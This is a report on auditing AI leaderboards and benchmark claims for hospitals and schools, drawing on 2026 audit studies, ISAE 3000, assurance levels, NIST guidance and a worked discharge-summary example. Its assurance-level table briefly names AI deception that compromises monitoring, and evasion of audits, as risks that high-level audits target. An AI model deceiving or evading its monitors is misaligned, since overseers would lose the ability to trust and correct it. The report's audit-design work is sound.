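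Local tests are also vulnerable to capture. Ho and colleagues name independence and resources as the two central problems of evaluation, and a hospital that tests its own purchase may lack both. The managers who chose the product may not want to hear that it doesn't work. A shared laboratory paid by developers has a reason to please them. One paid by hospitals or states would have less reason to please developers, though its large members could still steer it towards the products and patients they care about most.

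Buyers could also share a protocol and test locally. A university or a group of states would write the test cases and scoring rules, each hospital or district would run them on its own version of the product, and the sites would pool their results. Small sites would contribute to an estimate that none could produce alone, and each site could see whether its own results were unusual. Someone would have to pay for the coordination, and vendors' contracts would have to let customers share their findings.

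## Trial audits of leaderboards and the errors auditors made

A contractual right to an audit does little good if the audit is wrong. In 2026, three groups of researchers published audits of AI evaluations and reported failures in their own methods. None of them audited a medical or educational product, but several of their mistakes could happen in any audit that uses software to rescore answers.

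### Recurring faults in 1,045 leaderboards

Earlier work looked mainly at how well operators maintained their leaderboards. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,045 leaderboards for large AI models. More than half were on Papers With Code, a site where registered users could add, edit or delete scores. Only 35% of the leaderboards had a linked code repository, and 19% gave no paper, code or website for the models they ranked.

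The researchers counted 476 faults. Most involved parts of a leaderboard that were confusing, outdated, inaccessible, badly displayed, mismatched, missing, duplicated or unresponsive. One leaderboard listed hundreds of scores of −1, which is impossible, and MedBench, a medical leaderboard, lacked one of its datasets. By the end of the study, 207 faults had fixes and operators had acknowledged another 65. The evidence for the remaining 200 or so was almost entirely the researchers' own judgement, although no operator had refuted any of them.

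A careful visitor could have spotted most of these faults. Zhao and colleagues couldn't detect contamination, which usually happens outside the leaderboard. The 2026 audits looked for problems that visitors can't see.

### Rankings that change when only the rules change

Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, tested how far a ranking can move while the models stay the same. They call five choices the "evaluation contract": the scoring formula, the version of the answer key, the decision threshold, the output format and the language of the prompt. They could change the first three by rescoring saved predictions, but had to rerun the model to change the format or language.

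Most of Lu and colleagues' tests used systems that read a document and identify how the people, places and organisations in it are related. In the main example, they compared two systems on 498 documents, measuring how much better each did when a relation was stated in one sentence than when it was spread over several. With the original answer key, this gap was larger for the first system by 0.031 (95% interval 0.017 to 0.046). That key omitted thousands of true relations, so systems lost points for finding them. With a corrected key, the difference was −0.005 (−0.019 to 0.009). Because this interval includes zero, the change is better described as a clear difference that became a tie than as a reversal, the term Lu and colleagues use.

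The order of two systems changed in 13 of 57 such checks. Ten of those changes came from choosing whether to apply one fixed confidence threshold to every system or let each system use its own, so they are closer to one repeated finding than to ten separate ones. Changing the scoring formula never changed the order in these checks.

Ranks moved less on other tasks. Among 16 translation systems, one alternative scoring formula reordered 3 of the 120 pairs, and another reordered 10. Three coding models kept their order under stricter tests, even though the top model's pass rate on one benchmark fell from 83.5% to 76.8%.

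A simple condition shows when a lead is safe. If a rule change moves one model's score by $a$ and the other's by $b$, a lead of $d$ can't reverse as long as

$$|d| > |a| + |b|$$

A model that leads by 5 points therefore stays ahead after any change that moves each score by 2 points or less, while one that leads by half a point might not. This matters for crowded leaderboards such as the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Yang and Chen checked 394 leads between neighbouring models and found nearly all of them too small to have statistical support.

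A changed ranking doesn't prove that the old one was wrong. One system had a published lead of 0.33 points over another, but the order reversed when Lu and colleagues applied the corrected key to saved predictions. When they retrained both systems on corrected data, the original leader led again, by 0.48 points (0.07 to 0.88). They had to use their own retrained copies for the audit because the released models scored 3.6 to 10 points below their published results. An auditor could rarely retrain a commercial product and would need the developer's saved predictions instead.

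This kind of audit takes little computing time when the predictions have been saved. Fourteen rescoring checks, each with 10,000 resamples to estimate the uncertainty, took 47 seconds on an ordinary processor.

### Planting faults to test the auditor

Fault injection tests an auditor by planting known errors and counting how many the auditor finds. Lu and colleagues tested their audit software on five kinds of fault across 675 scenarios. The software detected every fault. It also raised no false alarms on 330 legitimate variants, though that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.15%.

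The software also had to locate each fault. It achieved 98.19%, below the researchers' target of at least 99%, so they reported this part of the test as a failure. The shortfall is small and would hardly matter in practice, but readers can recognise it only because the researchers recorded the target in advance.

These results are for neural prediction systems and don't show how well the same software would find, for example, a wrong dose in a medical answer key. Fault injection also tests only for the faults that somebody thought to plant, and at least two other faults got into the researchers' own work.

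One error was a bug in the program that read the models' output. The researchers found it while reconciling their audit log and fixed it by re-auditing the raw predictions, which they had kept. The other error affected a test in which three LLM judges scored 2,000 translations. The researchers counted the pairs of translation systems whose order was unstable when they resampled the translations. They reported zero unstable pairs for the three judges combined, but their software had stored a single average for each system, so resampling couldn't change their order. One clue was a confidence interval that ran from 0.70 to 0.70. The correct count was 9, compared with 13 to 15 for the individual judges, so combining the judges helped, but far less than the first result suggested.

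A hospital could test an auditor in a similar way by changing some answers in a copy of the answer key. It would need to plant quite a few errors, because an auditor who finds all of 10 planted errors might still miss up to 26% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. If the auditor finds all of 60 planted errors, that limit falls to about 5%.

The same test is useful for AI auditors, which are getting cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) puts the cost of a five-model audit of 50 complex tasks at under $15. It reports many defects in two benchmarks that people had already reviewed, though experts still had to check the findings. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which no model found more than 21.1% of the serious errors in scientific manuscripts. Newer models may well do better. The paper also warns that a detection rate can depend as much on the test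 as on the auditor, since an auditor can't be expected to flag a wrong value if the documentation doesn't specify the right one.

Outsiders can only partly verify when Lu and colleagues made their choices. They fixed their protocol on 3 October 2026 and logged 147 later amendments, but they recorded the timestamps themselves, and 34 amendments lack the digital fingerprints that would reveal later edits. Some of the data also predated the protocol, and the count of 13 rank changes was exploratory, not one of the main registered tests. Depositing the protocol with a third party before starting would have settled the question of timing with almost no effort.

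### A contamination audit with an inconclusive result

The second audit examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ranks AI agents on tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked at nine of the leaderboard's test setups and three routes by which answers could reach a model. They marked a route "closed" only if complete evidence showed it was blocked, and "unknown" if evidence was missing.

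| Route | Open | Partly open | Unknown | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure during training | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Looking up answers during the test | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks through the test software | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A route can be open without a model having used it. The researchers confirmed actual leaks in four setups, all through the test software, and one of these was historical. The leaderboard's repair log also recorded 29 visits to online copies of one benchmark, but a different agent from the one they were auditing had made them, so they left that case unresolved.

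Two of the researchers judged the evidence independently. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on 90 of 117 detailed judgements but on only 4 of the 9 judgements about whether a leak had occurred. A leaderboard operator accused of leaking answers would have good reason to ask for both sets of notes.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had memorised SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 real software problems. They matched each selected problem to one from the same software project that wasn't in the benchmark, and required the two fixes to be similar in size and less than about a year apart. They gave the models only a description of each problem, without the code, and asked which files needed changing. A model that remembered the benchmark should do better on the benchmark problems than on the matched ones.

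They started with 199 pairs. About 30% of the descriptions revealed a file name, so they removed every affected pair. They also dropped a pair whose two halves concerned the same underlying problem, which left 100 pairs.

GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark problems and 61% of the matched ones, a gap of 10 points (95% interval −3 to +23). DeepSeek's gap was 7 points (−7 to +21). Both results are compatible with either no memorisation or a lot of it. The formula Kotawala used for comparing models implies that, with this much variation, reliably detecting a 10-point gap would take about 345 pairs.

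More pairs wouldn't remove the biases, which could work in either direction. The matched problems were also public, so a model might have memorised both problems in a pair, which would hide the effect of memorisation. But people had selected the benchmark problems partly for their clear descriptions, which could create a gap without any memorisation.

### The scorer that missed four of five cases

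In a second test, the models had to reproduce the actual fix. The scorer counted a reply as a success if it contained an exact copy of a distinctive line from the accepted code. It counted only 3 successes in 168 replies. This low count alone does not justify concluding that the models rarely reproduce benchmark solutions.

Yang and colleagues first had people check a sample of replies. The reviewers found five that reproduced the specific fix, two from DeepSeek and three from GPT-4.1. The scorer had reported three successes, but only one was among these five. The other two, both from DeepSeek, were false positives.

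The scorer had passed an earlier check, in which the researchers compared replies with fixes for unrelated problems and found no matches. That check could reveal some kinds of false alarm but not missed cases. The researchers drew no conclusion from the 3 in 168 and called the result a measurement failure. This was clearly right, though the human check also had weaknesses. The reviewers knew which replies the scorer had flagged, the plan included no minimum detection rate, and five positive cases were too few to estimate the scorer's detection rate well.

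Many medical and educational rankings use automated scorers, and checks on these scorers often report overall agreement with human raters. When scorers look for something rare, they can agree with people almost all the time and still miss most cases. An auditor of a medical safety benchmark should therefore check how many of the severe errors identified by physicians were also caught by the scorer.

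### Five faults in one audit pipeline

The third study is the most candid about its own mistakes. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, set out to check five safety benchmarks with two small open models, using 200 questions per benchmark. They edited the questions in two ways. Changes to format or wording should leave a model's score alone, while changes to the meaning should usually move it. They summarised the result as a ratio:

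$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{effect of changing the meaning}}{\max(\text{effect of changing the format},\ \text{effect of rewording},\ 0.01)}$$

A high ratio suggests that the benchmark responds more to changes in meaning than to surface edits, but the ratio is easy to inflate by accident. If a change of meaning moves the score by 0.5 and the larger surface effect is 0.1, the ratio is 5. If a bug stops the surface edits from reaching the model, the measured surface effect is zero, so the denominator is set to its minimum of 0.01 and the ratio becomes 50.

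Something like this did happen, along with four other kinds of fault:

| Fault | What went wrong | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that had no effect | The program that built the final prompts ignored the format edits | On two benchmarks, none of these edits reached the models, which would make them look perfectly stable |
| Unreadable answers | A program could read only 44% of one model's answers on a truthfulness test | The other 56% counted as wrong, and the edits changed how many answers it could read |
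| Unfaithful scoring | The answer key for a bias test treated the stereotyped sentence as correct | A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness but meant an almost constant preference for stereotypes |
| Broken pairing | The error estimate treated the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated | The confidence intervals were unreliable, and one was 26.4 wide around a ratio of about 9.5 |
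| Unsuitable measure | On another bias test, a fair model should give the same answer whichever social group the question mentions | A ratio of zero could mean that the model was fair or that it was guessing |

The second fault closely resembles the one that led Hugging Face to rescore 3,751 models. Better code can't fix the last fault, because the ratio gives a model a better score for changing its answers on a test where a fair model shouldn't change them.

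Unfaithful scoring took two other forms. In one, the correct options always came first, so a model that favoured the first option could score 100%. Li and colleagues introduced the other while repairing the first. Their new scorer searched the 50 most likely next words for two label words. Usually neither was there, and the scorer gave the same default answer each time, so rewording a question appeared to have exactly zero effect. They noticed the error only when they inspected the raw probabilities.

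After the repairs, the verdict changed for 7 of the 10 combinations of model and benchmark. None of the 10 met all six of the researchers' conditions for a confirmed result, but this isn't evidence of the benchmarks' quality, because two of the conditions weren't yet fully in place and no combination could have met all six. The evidence on broken pairing is also weak, since the example came from a model the researchers had dropped and they had no direct comparison before and after the repair.

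### Why auditors need a record too

A hospital or school district that receives only an auditor's final verdict has to take it on trust, just as it would a leaderboard that publishes only a rank. Li and colleagues propose that auditors publish a log of every fault they find in their own work. Each entry would record how they found the fault, what a reader would have believed before the repair, how much the repair changed the result, and whether an earlier repair had caused the fault. Li and colleagues published a condensed version of their own log, but not the full log or the code, so outsiders couldn't yet rerun the repairs.

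An audit should also record the auditor's own choices, because readers can't judge how much a result means without knowing which analysis came first. In the memorisation test, Yang and colleagues had decided in advance to give each model three guesses per problem. If they had counted only the first guess, GPT-4.1's gap would have been 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30, and they could have reported an effect. That result disappeared when they gave each software project equal weight.

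Null results need the same care. An operator could truthfully advertise that independent researchers had found no significant evidence of memorisation, and a school district might conclude that the benchmark was uncontaminated. The district would need to see the interval, from −3 to +23, to know how little the test had ruled out.

These studies can't show how often audits go wrong. Each covers only a narrow set of tasks, and researchers who publish their own mistakes may be more careful than most, or may have had more mistakes to publish. Checking many audits for the same list of faults would give a better estimate. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) does this for cybersecurity benchmarks. It checks each benchmark for 15 possible faults and records separately whether a fault is present and how much it changes the score. No similar study of medical or educational audits seems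 to exist, and there may not yet be enough such audits to study.

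## What an auditable evaluation would contain

Most of the faults in the medical and education rankings can each be traced to a single step between a model and its published rank. For example, the problem with Meta's unreleased variants was which runs counted, and the problem with OpenEvidence's 660 questions was which items counted. An auditor can therefore check a ranking step by step, if the files were kept.

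### Eleven steps and the evidence for each

| Step | Evidence | Who holds it | Is public access enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the exact claim | Dated copies of the advertisement and the leaderboard | Anyone | Yes |
| Match the system tested to the system sold | Version, instructions, settings, search sources, host | Vendor and operator | No |
| Trace items and exclusions | Full item list, with the date and reason for each removal | Benchmark author or operator | Only if they publish both |
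| Obtain the log of all runs | Every run, including dropped settings and unpublished variants | Operator and vendor | No |
| Rerun a sample | Saved answers, scorer code, access to the tested version | Operator and vendor | Only for models anyone can download |
| Check the scorer against experts | Saved answers, rubric, the judge's log, new expert marks | Operator; the auditor recruits the experts | Only if the operator publishes the answers |
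| Recompute uncertainty and ties | Each system's score on each item | Operator | Yes, if published |
| Examine funding and conflicts | Ownership, payments, consulting contracts | Everyone involved | Partly |
| Compare the test with the intended use | Description of the items, the buyer's own cases | Operator and buyer | No |
| Record corrections | Change history and earlier versions of the table | Operator | Yes, if published |
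| Set an expiry date | Release notes and the purchase contract | Vendor and buyer | No |

An operator that kept everything in the second column would have a complete evaluation record. An outsider with only a web browser can establish exactly what is being claimed and, if the operator publishes enough, can also recompute ties and follow corrections. Most of the other steps require access to private material.

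Readers can't check a claim like "ranked first in healthcare" unless it specifies the version, test, date, measure and competitors. Rewriting the claim more precisely sometimes exposes the problem at once. OpenEvidence's perfect score, for example, becomes "Darwin matched the answer key on all 660 questions that the company kept from a test of 1,273", and a hospital reading this would know to ask why the company left out the other 613.

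The system sold can differ from the system tested even when both use the same model, because the vendor can change the standing instructions, the filters or the sources it searches. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this configuration drift. One remedy they propose is comparing statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models. A buyer can make a rough comparison by sending the same 50 prompts to both systems, if the vendor still offers the tested one.

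The log of runs is probably the hardest evidence to get, and without it an auditor can't rule out selective reporting of runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to label each run as debugging, development or a final test, and to record the settings they tried and discarded. An auditor can then count the final runs. A log with missing entries looks just like a complete log of fewer runs, so the auditor should also compare it with the bills from the companies that host the models. Ten runs of a 1,000-question test should appear as about 10,000 requests on an invoice.

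The log should also record which questions the evaluator used while adjusting prompts. The network recommends adjusting prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. A 500-question benchmark would then leave about 125 questions for the published result, and the margin of error for a model that gets 80% right would double from 3.5 points to 7. An evaluator that gives every model the same plain prompt can report results on all 500 questions because it has nothing to tune.

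An auditor can rerun a sample by rescoring the saved answers or by asking the model the questions again. Rescoring should reproduce the published score exactly, at least if the scorer is a program. Asking again won't, because answers vary between runs even at a temperature of zero. If 10% of a model's results flip from one run to the next, its average on 100 repeated questions can easily shift 6 points by chance. A fresh run of that size will catch a major fault, such as the wrong model or a reasoning setting that never reached the host, but small scoring errors only show up when the saved answers are rescored.

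When an operator corrects a ranking, it should keep the old table next to the new one and note the date of the correction, its cause and the systems affected, because a hospital may have signed a contract based on the old ranking. A result should also expire when the product gets a new model or new instructions, when test items leak, or after a fixed period. A year seems a reasonable maximum for a product on sale, though no research appears to support any particular number.

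### The roles in an assurance engagement

Accountants already have a general standard for independent checks, ISAE 3000, which covers almost anything except historical financial statements. ICAEW, an accountancy body, describes the usual arrangement as a relationship between three parties: one responsible for the subject, one that relies on the result, and the practitioner who checks it. The full text, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), separates five roles, which fit a leaderboard quite well:

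- The responsible party answers for the thing being measured. This is the vendor or developer.
- The measurer or evaluator applies the criteria, as a leaderboard operator does.
- The engaging party hires the auditor. It could be the vendor, the operator or a group of hospitals.
- The practitioner is the auditor.
- The intended users are the hospitals and school districts expected to rely on the report.

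One organisation can hold several of these roles, but the auditor has to be independent. OpenEvidence, for example, was both the responsible party and the measurer for its MedQA score.

In what the standard calls an attestation engagement, the operator produces the ranking and the auditor checks it. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring, as a laboratory would if a hospital paid it to test three products. A hospital that only wants to know which product to buy may be better off with a direct engagement, since it doesn't need someone else's ranking checked.

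The standard also has two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, for example that the operator calculated the ranking by its published rules. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error. A vendor could describe either as "independently assured", so buyers need to read the auditor's conclusion.

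Before accepting the job, the auditor must find that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that the intended users will have access to them. "Best AI for hospitals" fails this test, while "highest average score on these 240 cases under this rubric" could pass. The auditor must also expect to get the evidence. If the client restricts the work so severely that the auditor doesn't expect to be able to reach a conclusion, the auditor must decline unless a law requires the engagement. For example, the auditor might have to decline if a vendor wanted its first-place ranking audited but withheld the log of runs.

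Two smaller auditing rules would be useful for AI rankings. A client can't change the terms of an audit partway through without a reasonable justification, and even then the auditor can't disregard evidence collected before the change. If a vendor had paediatrics dropped from an audit after seeing the paediatric results, the auditor would still have to consider those results. The auditor must also consider materiality, meaning how large an error has to be to matter to users. For a ranking, an error could reasonably count as material if correcting it would change which systems share the lead.

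ISAE 3000 contains nothing specific to language models or discharge letters. Auditors can bring in outside experts on these subjects, but they have to assess the experts' competence and ask about interests that might affect their objectivity, so a pharmacist who consults for the vendor would be a poor choice.

### How much access the auditor needs

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for safety and security claims by the companies that build the most capable models, not for ranking note-drafting software. The dates and costs are their estimates from January 2026, and they attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs.

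| Level | Typical access | What it can still miss | Expected feasibility | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of querying several versions, with some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already feasible | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to a model's internals, samples of test logs and wider interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
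| AAL-3, high | Years of monitoring, with full access to models and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

A ranking audit doesn't match any one level. It needs little or no access to a model's internals, which suggests AAL-1. But at that level the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, and AAL-2 is the first level that lists cherry-picked results as detectable. It makes sense to give a ranking auditor ordinary query access and the test logs. The top two levels aim largely to catch concealed activity, such as undisclosed training runs, and would be excessive for a product that drafts letters.

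Brundage and colleagues also warn against auditing a company's best-behaved system and treating the result as typical. A hospital could make this mistake if a vendor had its premium product audited and then sold the hospital a cheaper one.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they stand to benefit from more demand for audits. They are fairly frank about their scheme's limits, though, and acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some other fields' standards.

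### What the official guidance adds

The best-known American guidance, NIST AI 800-2, is still a draft. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST published it in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December. A contract that only requires "compliance with NIST AI 800-2" refers to a text that may change, so a hospital would do better to copy the practices it wants into the contract.

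NIST AI 800-3, now finished, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions. It recommends considering a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty, and applies that model to 22 language models on three benchmarks. An auditor could use the difficulty estimates to find suspicious questions, a use NIST suggests. This is less open to favouritism than reviewing the questions one vendor's model got wrong. Like OpenEvidence's second review, though, it would miss a question whose answer key is wrong if every language model gave the same wrong answer, because the question would look easy.

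The method can also distinguish between models that consistently fail on the same questions and models that fail unpredictably. NIST compared two tasks on which models averaged roughly 83% and found that they answered more consistently on one of them when asked the same question repeatedly. This difference doesn't show up in the average, or in a test that asks each question once. For a hospital, a tool that always fails on the same sixth of cases is easier to manage than one that could fail on any case, because staff can learn which cases to handle themselves.

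The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July that the international network's document was complete. The network includes institutes from the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, among others. The document's guidance is strong on logs, settings and scorers. For example, it advises checking an LLM judge against human judgements on a representative sample. But it doesn't cover how to interpret results, build a new test, or study whether AI improves what people can do, so it wouldn't have helped much with the problems the Oxford and Nairobi studies found.

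Two NIST drafts come closer to those problems. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own goals. Comments closed on 6 October. Corporate Compliance Insights highlights its warning that a system optimised for a benchmark may perform worse in real use than its score suggests, and argues that passing a test built this way shouldn't become the goal either. The newer draft, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comments until 22 February 2027. SI stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" usually means how much AI improves people's performance compared with what they would use otherwise. That is the right thing to measure in clinics and classrooms, but it's too early to say whether this guidance will suit them.

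For the final report, a buyer could start from the minimum list in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED). Under this list, evaluators should publish the test's purpose and method, the exact system and settings, the result's limits and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest.

### Open items, sequestered tests and private records

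Keeping test items secret protects against contamination but prevents outsiders from seeing errors in the answer key. Releasing half the items isn't a very good compromise because developers can use published items to generate similar training material, as ISED points out. ISED concludes that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce this risk substantially.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) aims to run sequestered tests through a neutral body. Data providers supply a private dataset and a task, and model providers submit systems to be tested on it (NIST, 2026). The public leaderboard is meant to include measures of uncertainty. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the results of all submitted systems appear with the names of the organisations that submitted them, which should make it hard to submit several variants and publish only one result.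 A company could still test variants privately on similar data before submitting one.

The programme is at an early stage, having launched with three tests and results from a single model. The tests have 641, 10,000 and 3,000 trials, and none involves clinical writing or teaching. NIST cautions in its *FAQs* that performance on these tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data, and that a result isn't an endorsement. A company that advertised a tutor as "tested by NIST" because of its result on a genomics task would be ignoring both warnings.

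A hospital group could in principle become a data provider and have leading models tested on its own task without running the tests itself. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers partly by how easy their tests are to add. It promises to protect the data as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that isn't secret. The hospitals would still need legal authority to share patients' records.

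Secret items can also leak during the test. If an evaluator sends them through a vendor's ordinary API, the vendor's servers receive every question. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments in which the company can't observe the auditor's tests. They cite a trial of such an environment with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it covered only small systems that weren't in public use. For most buyers, the practical protection today is a contract that forbids the vendor from keeping test prompts or training on them.

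Someone independent of the operator still has to read the secret items. A small panel of paid experts could check the whole answer key under a confidentiality agreement, while the public gets a few example items and a description of how the items were written. The operator can also publish a digital fingerprint of the test file before anyone takes the test. When it retires and releases the items, readers can check the file against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody changed the questions or answers after seeing the results.

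An operator can't release patient notes or pupils' chats, even after retiring the test. ISED suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, trusted bodies and developers. This suggestion is mainly meant for dangerous information, but the same division works for private records. The public could see invented examples, the auditor could read real records on the hospital's own computers, and the vendor could receive a list of errors without identifying details.

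Removing identifying details from records can make some answers impossible to check. If a hospital deletes every date from a record, nobody can tell whether a discharge summary gives the right day for a follow-up scan. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same number of days hides the real dates and preserves the intervals between them.

### A hospital checks a vendor's first place

Suppose a hospital is considering buying a product that drafts discharge summaries, which a patient's own doctor reads to learn what happened in hospital and what needs to happen next. An invented leaderboard, with invented numbers, has tested 12 of these products on 240 hospital stays, using an LLM judge to score each draft out of 100. Vendor A came first with 88.4, followed by vendor B with 87.1 and vendor C with 86.8. Vendor A charges the most and advertises its first place. The hospital gets access to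 the leaderboard operator's evaluation record before signing a contract.

The first few checks go well for A. It confirms in writing that it still sells the tested version. The operator excluded 10 of the original 250 stays because their scanned pages were illegible. It did this before any product had run, so the exclusions couldn't have favoured anyone.

According to the log, A tested six versions and published the best. If the versions were equally good, and if each score had a standard error of 1.3 points and the errors had a correlation of 0.9, choosing the best would add about 0.5 points to the published score on average. That is more than a third of A's lead over B.

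The hospital then recomputes the uncertainty. The difference between A's and B's marks varies from stay to stay with a standard deviation of 14 points, so the 95% interval for the lead is

$$1.3 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{14}{\sqrt{240}} = 1.3 \pm 1.8$$

The interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1, which includes zero, so A and B are tied. If the difference between A and C has a similar spread, they are tied too. The hospital no longer has a reason to pay extra for first place, but it has no reason to reject A either, and might well accept A at a discount.

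Comparing the scorer with experts is the check that changes the decision. For 100 of the stays, a physician and a pharmacist read all three drafts against the patient's record, without knowing which product generated each draft. They look for errors that could seriously harm the patient, such as listing a blood thinner that the hospital had stopped.

| Product | Judge's average mark | Drafts with a serious error, out of 100 | Of these, flagged by the judge |
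|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 88.4 | 14 | 5 |
| Vendor B | 87.1 | 3 | 1 |
| Vendor C | 86.8 | 4 | 2 |

The judge missed 13 of the 21 serious errors because the rubric gave the whole medication list only 5 points out of 100, so a well-written draft with a dangerous entry could still score 95. On 12 hospital stays only A made a serious error, and on one stay only B did. If the two were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.3% of the time. The hospital drops A and chooses between B and C.

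The hospital still has to compare the test with its own use. It could run B and C on 50 of its own recent stays and record how many errors its doctors correct before they sign. If doctors catch four out of five serious errors, about 3 in every 100 of A's summaries would still contain one after signing, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 of B's, though doctors may catch fewer when they are tired at the end of a shift.

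If A had sponsored the leaderboard, that would have been a good reason to check the scorer first, but it wouldn't by itself have shown that A's drafts were worse.

The expert check takes about 150 hours of clinicians' time if each reviewer spends 15 minutes per draft. If the operator refuses to share the saved drafts, the hospital can have all three products draft summaries for its own past stays, as long as the contracts allow testing. The hospital would then learn which product makes fewer dangerous errors, which is what it needs to know, though not whether the leaderboard's judge was at fault. A buyer with little time could reasonably go straight to this test and skip most of the other steps.

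### What differs for a school buying a tutor

The hospital can find A's errors before any patient is affected, because an expert can check each document A produces against the record, whereas a school can't find out whether a tutor works until pupils have used it.

Expert marking is still useful for a first screen because teachers can spot wrong explanations and tutors that give the answer away. But in the GRE tutoring trial, experts clearly preferred some AI tutors to others, and the trial found no corresponding differences in learning. A tutor could therefore pass every other check and fail the comparison with intended use. This makes the comparison the step most likely to change a school's decision, particularly the result for whether pupils did better on a test they took without the tutor.

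The evidence is also split between the vendor, which usually has the chat logs, and the district, which has the test scores. An auditor needs to link them to tell whether pupils who learned little had used the tutor badly or had hardly used it. The district can replace names with codes and keep the list that matches them to itself, but the chats still won't be anonymous, because children type personal things into them. The auditor should therefore read a sample on the district's own system and take no copies.

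Matching the system tested to the system sold is also harder in schools, because a teacher can change a tutor's settings so that it gives answers instead of hints. The auditor should record both the settings used in the trial and the default settings pupils will get. Expiry dates also need more planning. A hospital can repeat its check of 100 stays after an update, but a district whose trial runs from September to May can't start again in February. The district should ask the vendor to freeze the version for the year or, if that isn't possible, to report the date of every change.

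### Cost, speed, trade secrets and auditors' pay

At an assumed $150 an hour, the expert check in the discharge-summary example would cost about $22,500. Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate is $300,000, more than most hospitals would pay to check one purchase, but it is for examining a powerful model's dangerous capabilities and its developer's decisions. Some of the work needs doing only once per leaderboard, because the items, the scorer and the statistics are the same for every buyer. Hospitals could share that cost, as they could with a shared laboratory, and pay separately only to test products on their own cases.

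A new model may be released before an audit is finished. This is a serious problem for an audit of one model's score, but less so for an audit of the leaderboard. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking each part as often as it changes: slow-changing parts on a schedule, major releases when they happen, and fast-changing behaviour by automatic monitoring. A leaderboard operator could have its items, scorer and publication rules audited once a year and rerun a fixed set of checks for each new model. It should also have experts read a few of each new model's answers, because a scorer that worked on older models can fail on one that writes its answers differently, as happened with DeepSeek's models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

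Trade secrets are a weaker objection to auditing rankings than to auditing safety. An auditor checking a rank mostly needs answers, marks and dates, and hardly ever the model's weights. A list of unpublished versions can reveal something about a company's plans, so a vendor may reasonably refuse to publish it. The auditor could instead read the list at the vendor's office and report only how many versions there were and whether the lead remains after the correction. Companies in merger talks already show sensitive files to small teams of rivals' representatives who stay out of the related business decisions.

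If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the company. A buyer can reasonably do the same, although a small vendor may refuse simply because it has no lawyer to draft an access agreement.

The most serious objection is that auditors will be lenient with the companies that pay them. ISAE 3000 requires independence but lets the audited company be the client, and credit rating agencies showed that graders can be lenient when sellers pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard terms for audits so that companies can't choose a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. From AAL-3 upwards, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. For a leaderboard, the obvious alternative is a fee shared among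 the hospitals or districts that use it, but this may be hard to collect because those that don't pay would benefit too.

Until someone solves that problem, vendors will probably pay for many audits. Buyers can ask for a list of every audit the vendor started, including abandoned ones, and for the auditor's log of faults and repairs. They can also ask for the engagement letter. ISAE 3000 requires written terms, which should show what the vendor asked the auditor to check and what the vendor left out.
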